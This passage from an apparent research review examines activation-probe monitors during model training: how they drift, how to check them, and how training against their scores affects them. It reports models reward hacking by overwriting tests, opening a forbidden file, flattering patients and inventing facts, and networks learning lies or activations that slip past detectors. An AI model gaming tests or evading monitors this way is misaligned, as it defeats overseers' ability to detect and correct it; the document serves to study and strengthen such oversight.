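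Canaries can only test for the behaviour they contain. A model that learns a new exploit may evade a monitor that still catches every exploit in the canary set. The set can also leak into the training data, and the network may then treat those texts differently from similar ones it has never seen. Shire and Kim had removed training examples whose opening prompt matched a test item, but later found 763 test items elsewhere in the conversations that one of their adapters had trained on. For the behaviour they cover, though, labelled canaries can catch deliberate changes that checks without labels miss.

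#### The same text through two checkpoints

In another check, the operator runs the model's current answers through both the current network and an old checkpoint on which the monitor was known to work, then compares the monitor's scores. The text is identical, so any difference comes from the change in the network. If an answer scores 0.9 on the old checkpoint and 0.2 on the new one, that suggests the activations have drifted.

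Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used this comparison in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, that could cheat on programming tasks by overwriting the function that runs the tests. In runs that penalised alarms, the probe at first missed hacks because of their wording, as shown by the fact that it also missed them when it read the original model's activations. The scores for identical text began to fall only after hacking had become common. A comparison made only at the end of training would have shown both problems but not which came first.

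The comparison needs no labels, but without them it can't show whether a low score is correct. An answer that scores low on both checkpoints may be honest work or an exploit that the monitor missed both times. The operator also has to keep the old checkpoint and run each test text twice.

#### A fresh probe

A fresh-probe test, the refitting comparison that Duan ran, fits a new probe to the current checkpoint and compares it with the old monitor. If the new probe works and the old monitor doesn't, the monitor is out of date. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a new probe worked even after a network had learned to evade a frozen one. The result is harder to interpret when the new probe also does poorly, as with Ravulapalli and Chadha's partial recovery.

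A fresh probe can also give a misleading result if its training labels are ambiguous. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to play a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are always opposite on rival trials but always the same on ally trials, so a probe fitted only to ally trials can learn either one.

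For a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied on every rival trial tested, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 at detecting the true bit on those trials. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial, with about twice as many training examples, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was therefore still readable, although the first probe's low score could be mistaken for evidence that the model had hidden or inverted it.

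Refitting can produce the same illusion even when the network hasn't changed. Jayabahu kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and varied only the wording of the instructions. Probes refitted to ally trials under each of 14 wordings had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986.

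The refitted probe is sometimes the better guide. On a related task where the model had to work out the bit for itself, frozen probes fell as low as 0.282 while refitted ones reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both, and including labelled deceptive examples when fitting a truth probe. The evidence comes from a game with one-character answers, and in the main experiments the probe may just be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. But the ambiguity would affect any deception monitor fitted only to text in which the model behaves as instructed.

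#### Independent labels for behaviour

The most direct check is to examine the model's behavior without using its activations, for example by running its code against tests it can't alter or by having people read a random sample of its answers. The sample must include answers the monitor didn't flag. In the example above, if the monitor has stopped detecting hacks, about 17% of the unflagged answers are hacks, so a random 50 of them would contain about eight. If the model has really improved, fewer than 0.5% are hacks, and a random 50 would probably contain none.

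Random samples of this size are too small to detect rare behaviour. If none of 300 sampled answers is bad, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. If the model deceives someone once in 10,000 answers, random sampling will almost never find it, so the operator has to rely more heavily on canaries.

The labels can be wrong too. Ustaomeroglu and Qu labelled responses using fixed rules that checked the final answer for known exploits. By those labels, their monitor caught every hack among the 553 responses and raised 14 false alarms. But in ten of the 14, a language model reading the full text found reasoning related to an exploit. One of these responses had committed to cheating but ended before it produced any code, so there was no exploit for the rules to detect. Language models used as judges also have blind spots, and several judges may share them. When Wong and colleagues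 trained with penalties from one judge, the accuracy of three other judges also fell by 30 to 34%.

#### Reading the results together

No single check separates all the possible explanations, but together they usually do:

| Explanation for fewer alarms | Stored bad examples | Current answers on old and new checkpoints | Fresh probe | Behavioural labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour improved | Still flagged | Similar scores | Works | Few bad answers |
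| Activations drifted | Often missed | Bad answers score lower on the new one | Works | Bad answers continue |
| Behaviour took a new form | Still flagged | Low scores on both | Works on old examples | Bad answers continue in a new form |
| Property is no longer linearly readable | Often missed | Bad answers score lower on the new one | Fails | Could go either way |
| Behaviour improved and activations drifted | Often missed | Few bad answers to compare | Works | Few bad answers |

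Canaries are a sensible first check because they need no new labels or old checkpoint. If they still trigger the alarm at the usual rate, the main remaining worry is a new form of the behaviour, and the best way to look for it is to check a random sample of unflagged answers. If they trigger the alarm less often, a fresh probe shows whether refitting is likely to help.

The last row is easy to misread because the model's behaviour did improve while the monitor was failing. In a case Wong and colleagues report, hacking was suppressed and alarms fell from about 60% to near zero, while the probe's detection rate on stored hacks fell from 89% to 48%. Even at 48%, the probe would have flagged about 5% of answers from a model that hacked in 10% of them, so the near-absence of alarms was still good evidence that hacks like the stored ones had become rare. But the probe had lost nearly half of its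 sensitivity, and an operator who looked only at the model's behaviour would have kept using the weakened probe in the next stage of training without knowing.

### Drift as an alarm

Movement of a network's activations in a direction associated with bad behaviour can be a warning sign. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses this movement to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

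They first compute seven directions in the original model, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they pair 30 questions with five instructions that embody it and five that contradict it, then take the difference between the average activations under the two sets of instructions. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the current model, average the activations at the last token, and measure how far this average has moved along each direction since the start.

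The result is seven numbers per checkpoint. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses these numbers to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and the alarm goes off when the predicted rate exceeds 6%. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a separate predictor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using LoRA runs on four datasets, and tested it on three others. The alarm missed four of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and went off on five of 251 safe ones (2.0%).

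The direction in which the activations moved mattered a great deal. A predictor that used only the total distance they had moved missed 24% of dangerous checkpoints, and one that used seven directions for traits such as formality and humour missed 37%. In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. For Llama and Qwen, the harmless training moved the activations about two-thirds to three-quarters as far as the dangerous training did, but no harmless run became misaligned, and false alarms stayed at 0.9%.

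The alarm gives little advance notice. In 24 dangerous runs, it went off before the model's behaviour crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main benefit is that it can reduce testing by indicating which checkpoints need a full behavioural test. It also can't show that any other monitor is still valid, since a deception probe may become inaccurate during training that doesn't change the model's traits.

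The calibration is specific to the kind of training. When Nghiem and colleagues switched to full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, the same predictors missed about 21% of dangerous checkpoints, because the activations moved as far in ten steps as they had in roughly 60 steps of LoRA. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a random forest calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and recalibrating it on the larger model reduced the miss rate to 16%. The calibration data must also include dangerous runs. Withholding three datasets of harmful advice raised the miss rate to 7.6%, and withholding the extreme-sports data, the only other source of misalignment in all four models, raised it to 68%.

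The method also failed when the model was misaligned at the start, and recalibration didn't fix that. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the same seven directions would reveal misalignment that develops during reinforcement learning.

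## What happens when the network is trained on the monitor's own score?

Training a network on a monitor's score can damage the monitor far more than ordinary drift does, depending on how training uses the score. If gradients flow through the probe, it can stop raising alarms within a few hundred updates. The same probe usually keeps most of its accuracy when the score only changes the reward, but then the greater risk is that the network learns to write text the probe misses.

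### Four routes from a score to the weights

Suppose a network cheats in a share p of its answers, and a monitor imposes a penalty c on each cheating answer and none on honest ones. The average penalty per answer is pc. Training can halve it by halving p, so that the network cheats less often, or by halving c, so that its activations look less suspicious when it cheats.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write this distinction in a general form. Let τ be an answer, π(τ) the probability that the network writes it, and c(τ) its penalty. The gradient of the average penalty with respect to the weights is

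E[c(τ) ∇log π(τ)] + E[∇c(τ)].

The log π term changes how likely the network is to write each answer. The ∇c term changes the activations that the monitor reads, which changes the penalty on an answer the network has already written.

A loss penalty includes the ∇c term, because gradients flow through the probe into the weights. A reward penalty subtracts the score from the reward as a plain number, so only the log π term remains. Screening removes flagged answers from the training batch, and the network learns nothing from them. With a frozen copy, the score again enters as a reward, but it comes from an old checkpoint that reads the network's answer. (A frozen probe, by contrast, reads the current network.)

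| Route | What an update changes | How the unwanted behaviour can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Loss penalty | The activations for a given text | Its activations stop triggering the probe |
| Reward penalty | Which answers the network writes, and activations as a side effect | It takes a form the probe misses, or its activations drift |
| Screening | Which answers the network learns from | Missed cases still earn full reward |
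| Frozen copy | Which answers the network writes | It takes a form that the old checkpoint scores as acceptable |

The side effect in the second row arises because the same weights produce both the text and the activations. An update that makes low-scoring answers more likely can also lower the scores of other answers, and the monitor then scores the next batch using the changed activations. Experimental results differ on how much this matters.

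### Gradients through the probe

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared loss penalties with reward penalties on the same programming tasks. Their monitor, RET (Representational Effective Theory), reads the activations at one layer and compresses everything up to the current token into 128 numbers. They trained it to predict the next set of numbers from the current one, and trained one of the numbers to indicate reward hacking.

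The original GPT-OSS-20B hacked in only five of 1,995 answers, so it couldn't supply enough examples. Another language model wrote 1,035: 534 that used an exploit, 247 that considered one and rejected it, and 254 that solved the problem without mentioning exploits. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran these through the original network and fitted RET to the activations. After 360 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the network hacked in about half of its answers. The unchanged monitor separated the hacking tokens from the rest with an AUROC of 0.995.

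Neither the synthetic text nor the drift had made the monitors much worse. Monitors fitted to the trained network's own answers, or to its own activations, caught the same hacks with a similar number of false alarms. But training had not yet used the monitor's score, and this comparison covers only one fairly small LoRA update.

They then repeated the reinforcement learning from the start with a loss penalty, for 720 steps with three random seeds. The penalty applied to every token that scored above a cut-off, and its gradient passed through the frozen monitor into the network. They did not change how answers were rewarded. The penalty contained only the ∇c part of the formula, so it could reduce hacking only by changing activations that the network also used to generate text.

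Two versions of RET kept hacking low for roughly 300 steps. By step 720, the main version had failed in all three seeds, as had a linear probe and a simpler monitor based on the difference between average hacking and non-hacking activations. The other version had failed in one seed.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu replayed 278 known hacks through the network from each of the 12 runs, and none triggered an alarm at the original threshold. This was true even for the two runs in which hacking had stayed near zero, so a low hacking rate did not show that the monitor still worked.

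The main RET monitor still had an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.993 on individual tokens, so the failure was in the threshold. This is unsurprising, because the penalty stopped once a token scored below 0.5, while the alarm needed at least 20 tokens above 0.7. Any network that fully avoided the penalty would therefore not trigger the alarm. A new threshold might have restored the monitor, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't test one.

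Fel and colleagues found damage to the original probe that a new threshold could not repair. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed to give fewer harmful answers, using the per-token penalty from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64. After 400 updates on Mistral, it was 0.30, so the probe usually scored harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87, so the network still represented harmfulness in a form that a linear probe could read.

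One experiment tested whether gradients through the probe degrade it. The experiment started from a training objective that took its scores from a frozen copy, then added a penalty with gradients through the original probe. Adding the penalty lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each figure comes from a single seed, but the comparison changes only the penalty, and the effect appears in both models.

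Moving the old monitor to another layer wouldn't have helped much. The penalty acted at layer 19, but probes fitted to the original network lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards, because the gradient passes back through all the earlier layers. The change in angle of the harmfulness direction was again a poor guide to how well the original probe still worked. On Mistral, the direction turned by up to 62 degrees with gradients through the probe and by about 50 degrees with a frozen-copy reward, yet the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84 in the frozen-copy run.

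The monitors, models and penalties all differed, so it isn't clear why RET kept its ranking while the linear probes lost theirs. An operator whose monitor has stopped flagging outputs after this kind of training should therefore fit a new probe before assuming a new threshold is enough.

### When the score only changes the reward

In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's reward-penalty runs, each token that RET flagged received a 4-point penalty, and an answer with enough high-scoring tokens lost its 4-point bonus for passing the tests. No gradient passed through the monitor. Hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three seeds, and the network solved more unseen problems without hacking than when trained without a monitor. In the replay test, the monitor still caught nearly all the stored hacks at its original threshold.

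A linear probe suppressed hacking just as well when used in the same way, so the benefit came more from how the monitor was used than from RET's extra machinery. But a bad monitor still fails when used this way. The difference-of-means monitor also flagged ordinary text, and in its run the reward fell to zero and training stopped at step 90.

Fel and colleagues tested the probe's score as a loss and as a reward on a number puzzle. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target, and the exact number was in a file that the model had been told not to open. With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Both kinds of activation-based penalty nearly eliminated file openings, and honest solutions rose to between 96% and 98%. Fel and colleagues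 counted file openings directly, so this improvement doesn't depend on the probe being right.

The probe lost more accuracy when gradients passed through the score than when they did not. Fel and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives and is 0.5 for guessing. With gradients through the score, balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates. Without them, it fell to between 0.87 and 0.90. A refitted linear probe reached at least 0.97 in every case.

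Wong and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three environments, each with a loophole. The model could overwrite the tests in programming tasks, earn partial credit in medical chat by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and earn credit for detail in short biographies by inventing facts. They ran each configuration with ten seeds, and the model found the loopholes without any prompt or earlier training that encouraged cheating.

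In the programming environment, the probe was trained on data from other tasks, and the network received a fixed penalty whenever the probe's score crossed a threshold chosen to give 5% false positives. Most runs still ended in hacking. The probe's score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.24 lower on the trained network than on the original network reading the same text (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37).

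Wong and colleagues fitted a better probe to examples from three earlier runs in the same environment. When they repeated those runs with the training data in the same order, the probe suppressed hacking and its score didn't drift. In seven runs with a new order, it still suppressed hacking, but its score on identical text fell by 0.32. These seven runs are the more realistic guide, because an operator can't normally fit a monitor to an earlier copy of the exact run it will be used on.

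#### Did the penalty cause the drift?

Activations drift in ordinary training too, so drift during a run with a penalty doesn't prove that the penalty caused it. Wong and colleagues have two pieces of evidence that the penalty did cause drift. Drift was larger when the monitor supplied more of the reward, although the correlation was weak (0.24 in magnitude, explaining about 6% of the variation). When they dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them, the probe's scores on identical text didn't fall, even though the network kept hacking.

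Wong and colleagues say this contradicts *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), a study of deception probes in reinforcement learning. By their account, that study found that networks changed their activations to evade a probe when the loss optimised against it directly, but that an ordinary reward penalty gave them no incentive to do so. They also cite it as evidence that either kind of training can lead to honesty or to evasion, so a reward penalty isn't automatically safe just because it leaves the activations alone.

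GRPO's formula supports the view in the *Atlas*. GRPO compares answers that the same weights produced, so a penalty in the reward can favour one text over another, but it never directly rewards weights that give the same text a lower score. Fel and colleagues' results also fit this view. In the number puzzle, a probe lost about as much accuracy when the reward came from a separate frozen model as when it came from the network's own activations. With a frozen model, the network gains nothing by changing its activations, so most of that loss was probably ordinary drift.

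But the formula describes one update, while training consists of hundreds, and each changes the activations that determine the next set of rewards. Wong and colleagues' in-domain runs also show that the drift can appear without hacking. Their model was smaller than the others and their probe had a different design, and either difference could have affected the result. In direct comparisons, reward penalties do much less damage than gradients through the probe. It is still unknown whether the penalties add to ordinary drift.

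#### How large should the penalty be?

A small penalty may leave hacking profitable even if the monitor catches it. In the programming environment, passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned another 0.5, so an undetected hack was worth 3.5. If the penalty is w times the 3 points for passing, and the monitor catches a share t of hacks, the average hack earns

3.5 − 3wt.

An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns about 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55, ignoring false alarms. With w = 0.5, hacking earns at least 2.0 even when the monitor catches every hack. With w = 1, an honest attempt earns more than hacking only if the monitor catches more than about 65% of hacks.

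Wong and colleagues found that when penalties were light or infrequent, the model hacked and incurred them, without first learning to evade the probe. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but caused other problems. When they doubled the penalty's weight and made the penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave hardly any correct answers.

Easier problems shift the same comparison because honest solutions are rewarded more often. Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems ended in hacking, but only 60% of runs on an easier set did. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems hadn't merely delayed hacking.

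### Dropping flagged answers

Screening does more to protect the monitor than to reduce hacking. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem, eight of them hacks, and the monitor flags six of the hacks. That leaves eight honest answers and two hacks. If only two of the honest answers pass the tests, half of the top-scoring answers are hacks, and the update makes similar hacks more likely. The six flagged hacks have no effect on the update, so it doesn't train the network away from hacking either.

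This is roughly what happened in Wong and colleagues' programming runs. With a probe as the filter, there was no drift, but the network kept hacking in ways the probe would also have missed on the original network. Screening with a language model as the judge worked no better than penalties. In Fel and colleagues' number puzzle, removing the attempts that opened the forbidden file prevented the behaviour in only one of three seeds, while activation-based penalties prevented it in all three.

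Screening can still be useful when the monitor catches most cases. In medical chat, Wong and colleagues combined screening with a lower threshold and easier questions, and the rate of sycophantic answers fell to that of a model trained without the loophole, with little loss of medical accuracy. The same approach helped little with the biographies. The probe had caught 68% of invented material in its own training data, but it caught only about 30% of the invented material the model produced once hacking was established.

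### Asking a frozen copy

Running the monitor on a frozen copy of the network prevents the network being trained from earning reward by changing its activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this method to reduce hallucinations in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They first ran the original model on questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, picked out the factual claims and labelled each as supported or hallucinated. Prasad and colleagues then fitted probes to the original model's activations to find claims and estimate whether they were false.

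During training, whenever a probe flagged a claim, the model had to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it. Another pair of probes scored the retractions and corrections by reading the original model's activations as it processed the trained model's text. The reward multiplied their score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so the model couldn't earn a high reward with unreadable text.

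After 360 steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of the reduction came from the corrections themselves, including their influence on the text that followed, and from sampling 32 candidate corrections and choosing the best. Without either, the trained model hallucinated 10% less than the original. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

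Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained network. They used the probes to choose among 32 candidate corrections, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The success rates were essentially the same. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one seed and tests only how the probes rank candidates. The ranking can stay accurate even when the scores shift enough to make a fixed threshold unreliable. The researchers also warn that evasion might appear with further optimisation.

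#### The price of reading only the text

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* why the method blocks changes to the activations. The reward depends only on the text and on a model that never changes, so two networks that write the same text receive the same reward whatever their internal states. The method's main weakness as a monitor is also that its score doesn't depend on those internal states.

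Suppose a network learns during training that a company has withdrawn a drug, then tells a user the drug is still on sale. The frozen copy did not receive that training, so it may process the statement as true. A probe on the trained network might detect the lie, because that network represents the fact it is contradicting. The copy can be used to check whether the text resembles deception it recognises, but it has no access to the trained network's representation of the facts. This limitation matters less for harmful instructions or exploits in code, where the text itself usually contains the evidence.

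The frozen copy also has to score text it did not generate, which can move further from the probe's training data as training continues. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments, a frozen-copy reward cut the average harmfulness score on one set of prompts from about 0.7 to 0.01, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for training with gradients through a probe. But the models trained with the frozen-copy reward also refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 2% to 10% for the gradient method. Mistral answered 67% of the safe prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint, down from 91% before training.

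In longer runs, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the copy scored as harmless. Wolf and colleagues had a related problem when they trained a model to write exercises of a suitable difficulty for another model. With a single fixed probe as the reward, the exercises narrowed to one topic. In both studies, the text shifted towards whatever the probe scored favourably, and the monitor's own score wouldn't have revealed the problem.

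A frozen copy needs memory for a second network and an extra pass over every answer. It removes the incentive to change activations but doesn't stop ordinary drift, so an operator who wants to use the same probe on the trained network still has to check that it works there.

### How accurate must the detector be?

If a network can earn reward only through its text, the outcome depends on how much bad text the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, measured this for deception. They built 65,000 examples in which a user asks about something in the prompt and receives a truthful or deceptive answer. They fitted a linear lie detector to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest.

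The labels imitated a reviewer who prefers convincing lies but rejects those the detector exposes. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Cundy and Gleave turned these values into preferences between answers, fitted a reward model to the preferences, and trained the network with GRPO. The detector therefore influenced training only through the labels, and the network's changing activations never affected its reward.

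When the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies, the trained network deceived in more than 85% of its answers. With a detector that caught 95%, it deceived in only 8%, and the change between these outcomes was abrupt.

Based on the point values alone, the tipping point should be much lower. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a random lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points on average, which beats the 1 point for telling the truth only when t is below one-third. At t = 70%, a random lie earns −0.1 points on average, yet the network still learned to lie. It must have found the kinds of lie that the detector tended to miss, and its lies did almost always pass. A detector's average accuracy on stored examples therefore overstates how well it protects against a network that can search for lies the detector misses.

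How much the network can search also matters. Cundy and Gleave ran a version with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on fixed pairs of answers and never has the network write and test its own. Deception stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. The network couldn't try many lies and see which ones earned a high reward, so it mostly learned the general preference in the labels.

Another safeguard was a KL penalty, which discourages the network from assigning text very different probabilities from those of a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong KL penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one allowed undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The strength of the penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies. The penalty helped because the reference model was already fairly honest, and it would not give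 this protection if the reference model were deceptive.

Lowering the detector's threshold can be enough to cross the tipping point. In this experiment, allowing 1% false positives instead of 0.1% raised detection from about 68% to 91%. Cundy and Gleave recommend detection above 90%, a strong KL penalty, training on fixed pairs where possible, and a separate monitor to check for evasion. Their detector scores all come from the original model's activations, so the experiment can't show whether the detector would still have worked on the trained network.

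## Does updating the probe along with the network keep it valid?

Refitting the probe after every network update blocks the easiest way to evade it, which is to shift all the activations past a fixed boundary. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) tested this method. The networks became much less harmful, and new probes could still detect harmfulness in their activations. But new probes could also detect it in networks trained against a frozen probe, so refitting may not be the reason it stayed detectable.

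### The training loop

The main experiments used two models that readily answer harmful requests: Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, whose developers never trained it to refuse, and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed. Libon and colleagues fitted a linear probe to 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from a public dataset, giving every token the label of the answer it belonged to. They then repeated four steps up to 50 times:

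1. The current network answers eight harmful and eight benign prompts. Text that the monitored network writes itself is on-policy text.
2. The probe scores every token of these answers from the activations at layer 19.
3. The network's weights change, through a LoRA adapter, to lower the scores. Gradients pass through the probe, but the probe itself stays fixed during this step.
4. The changed network reads the 1,500 stored answers again, and the probe trains for another 2,000 steps on the new activations, starting from its current weights.

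The third step minimises the loss

L = (1/|T|) Σ max(0, 1 + z(h_t)) + β KL(p_base ‖ p_θ),

where the sum runs over the set T of tokens in the 16 new answers, h_t is the activation at token t, and z(h_t) is its score, which is positive on the harmful side. The first term averages the per-token penalty introduced earlier, which is zero for scores of −1 or lower. If there are several probes, the loss adds up their penalties.

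The second term is a KL penalty that keeps the trained network's next-token probabilities, p_θ, close to the original network's, p_base, on benign exchanges. This helps the trained network retain its other abilities. The weight β was 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama.

Nobody labels the new answers, and the loss pushes every token towards the benign side whether the answer is good or bad. Only the refit uses labels, and those belong to off-policy text, which the network didn't generate. This reduces labelling but adds computation, because the network has to process 1,500 stored answers for every 16 it learns from.

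### A boundary that follows the activations

Suppose harmful answers score 2 and benign ones −2, with the boundary midway between them at 0. If the network lowers every score by 3, harmful answers score −1 and benign ones −5. The penalty is now zero, although the answers are as harmful as before. A refitted probe would put its boundary midway again, at −3 on the old scale. Harmful answers would then score 2, and each of their tokens would again receive a penalty of 3.

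In the frozen-probe runs, much as in the first half of this example, the scores of harmful and benign answers fell together until the harmful answers were on the benign side and the penalty reached zero. But harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for both models. A language model rated harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how useful an answer would be to someone who wants to do harm.

If the probe's boundary moves with the activations, shifting them helps the network only briefly. The network can still lower its loss by writing answers whose activations resemble those of the stored benign answers, which usually means writing more benign text. It could also stop distinguishing harmful from benign text internally, or represent its own text differently from the stored answers. Either change would stop the monitor from detecting harmful text the network writes. However, the loss doesn't directly push the activations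 of the stored harmful answers towards those of the benign ones, because the stored answers are used only to fit the probe.

The table gives results for a single linear probe. Libon and colleagues measured harmfulness on 40 requests not used in training, and AUROC with a new probe fitted after training ended. For each run, they chose the checkpoint that was least harmful on a separate set of prompts, among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

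| Probe during training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | New probe's AUROC, Mistral | New probe's AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated after each step | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Refitted from scratch after each step | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

A set of 16 probes reading non-linear features showed the same contrast. Harmfulness fell to 0.01 on Mistral and 0.05 on Llama when the probes were updated, but was 0.67 and 0.63 when they were frozen.

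The updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, which Libon and colleagues attribute to the harmfulness direction moving as the network changed. Some of the turning may have another cause, because many directions can separate the same two classes. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten toxicity probes to the same unchanged network, each on a different sample of 500 responses. The average cosine between two of these probes was 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. A large angle between probes therefore doesn't prove that the network's representation has turned by that much.

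#### Honesty

Libon and colleagues used the same loop to make Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest. They fitted the probes to examples of models instructed to lie or tell the truth, applied the penalty at 16 layers, and trained for at most 30 steps. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then tests whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. In one example, the original model agreed to write an article calling *Tyrannosaurus rex* a hoax and invented whistleblowers to support the claim, while the trained model objected that the premise was false.

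The share of answers consistent with the model's beliefs rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, 0.70 with sets of non-linear probes and 0.75 with sets of linear ones. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the most honest of up to 30 checkpoints using the same 100 prompts they report results on. They give no results for frozen probes in this experiment, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from updating the probes.

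### Updating or starting again?

An updated probe continues training from its current weights, while a probe refitted from scratch repeats the whole initial fit, which takes 5,000 steps for a linear probe. Both methods reduced harmfulness far more than a frozen probe did. On Llama, harmfulness was lower with refitting for the linear probe (0.10 against 0.22), but lower with updating for the 16 non-linear probes (0.05 against 0.22). On Mistral, it was 0.03 to 0.04 lower with updating, which is weak evidence with only 40 requests.

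The two methods differed more when Libon and colleagues tried to undo the training by abliteration, which removes the directions in a model's activations that produce refusals. Abliteration raised the harmfulness of the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. In the four models trained with updated probes, harmfulness changed by between −0.03 and +0.07. In three of the four trained with probes refitted from scratch, it rose by 0.18 to 0.22. The reason is unclear, but updating the probes, which takes less computation than refitting them, was at least no worse.

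Updating the probe probably matters less when its score only changes a reward, because no gradient flows through the probe to push activations across its decision boundary. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of research on training with model internals, notes that refitting the probe periodically made little difference to honesty in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which used a reward penalty.

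### Can a new probe still read the network?

Across both kinds of updated detector, new linear probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. The original models' figures were 0.88 to 0.89 and 0.99, so training had reduced AUROC little or not at all.

Updating the probe doesn't explain this, since new probes did equally well after the network was trained against frozen ones. Fel and colleagues also found that new probes worked after 400 training updates against a frozen probe. Wehner and Fritz got a similar result when they fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on toxic comments with a penalty from a frozen toxicity probe. A new probe then had an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.958 after the same fine-tuning without the penalty. That was one run on a small model, but the new probes were applied to the trained model's own responses, as a working monitor would be.

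Libon and colleagues mostly tested their new probes on text the trained network hadn't written. The main test used answers from the public dataset, and another used answers from the original model. These tests show that the network still distinguishes harmful from benign text when it reads it. They are weaker evidence that a probe would catch harmful text the trained network writes, especially if training has changed the form of that text.

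The reported AUROC is also the best across all layers. When the researchers fitted new probes at every layer, most layers stayed readable, but some later layers became harder to read in the runs that refitted probes from scratch. An operator who always reads one of those layers would get a lower AUROC than the reported one.

The near-perfect AUROC for honesty applies to instructed lies like those in the probe's training data. On MASK, where the model lies under pressure, a new probe had an AUROC of 0.73 on the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. Training didn't cause this weakness, but the lies that became less frequent were ones the probes detected poorly from the start.

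One of the harmlessness examples may show the opposite problem, false alarms. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb dish", and a new probe assigned its highest scores to the word "bomb". Libon and colleagues take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the probe could also be reacting to an alarming word in a harmless recipe.

#### When the stored examples no longer match the behaviour

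A probe refitted on stored text can fail even if the network still represents the behaviour clearly. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes an experiment from *The Obfuscation Atlas* in which models learned, through ordinary reinforcement learning, to pass a programming test by writing the expected answer into the code. General deception probes, including probes fitted after training, fell from an AUROC of about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 at detecting this hardcoding. A new probe fitted to examples from the programming task scored 1.00.

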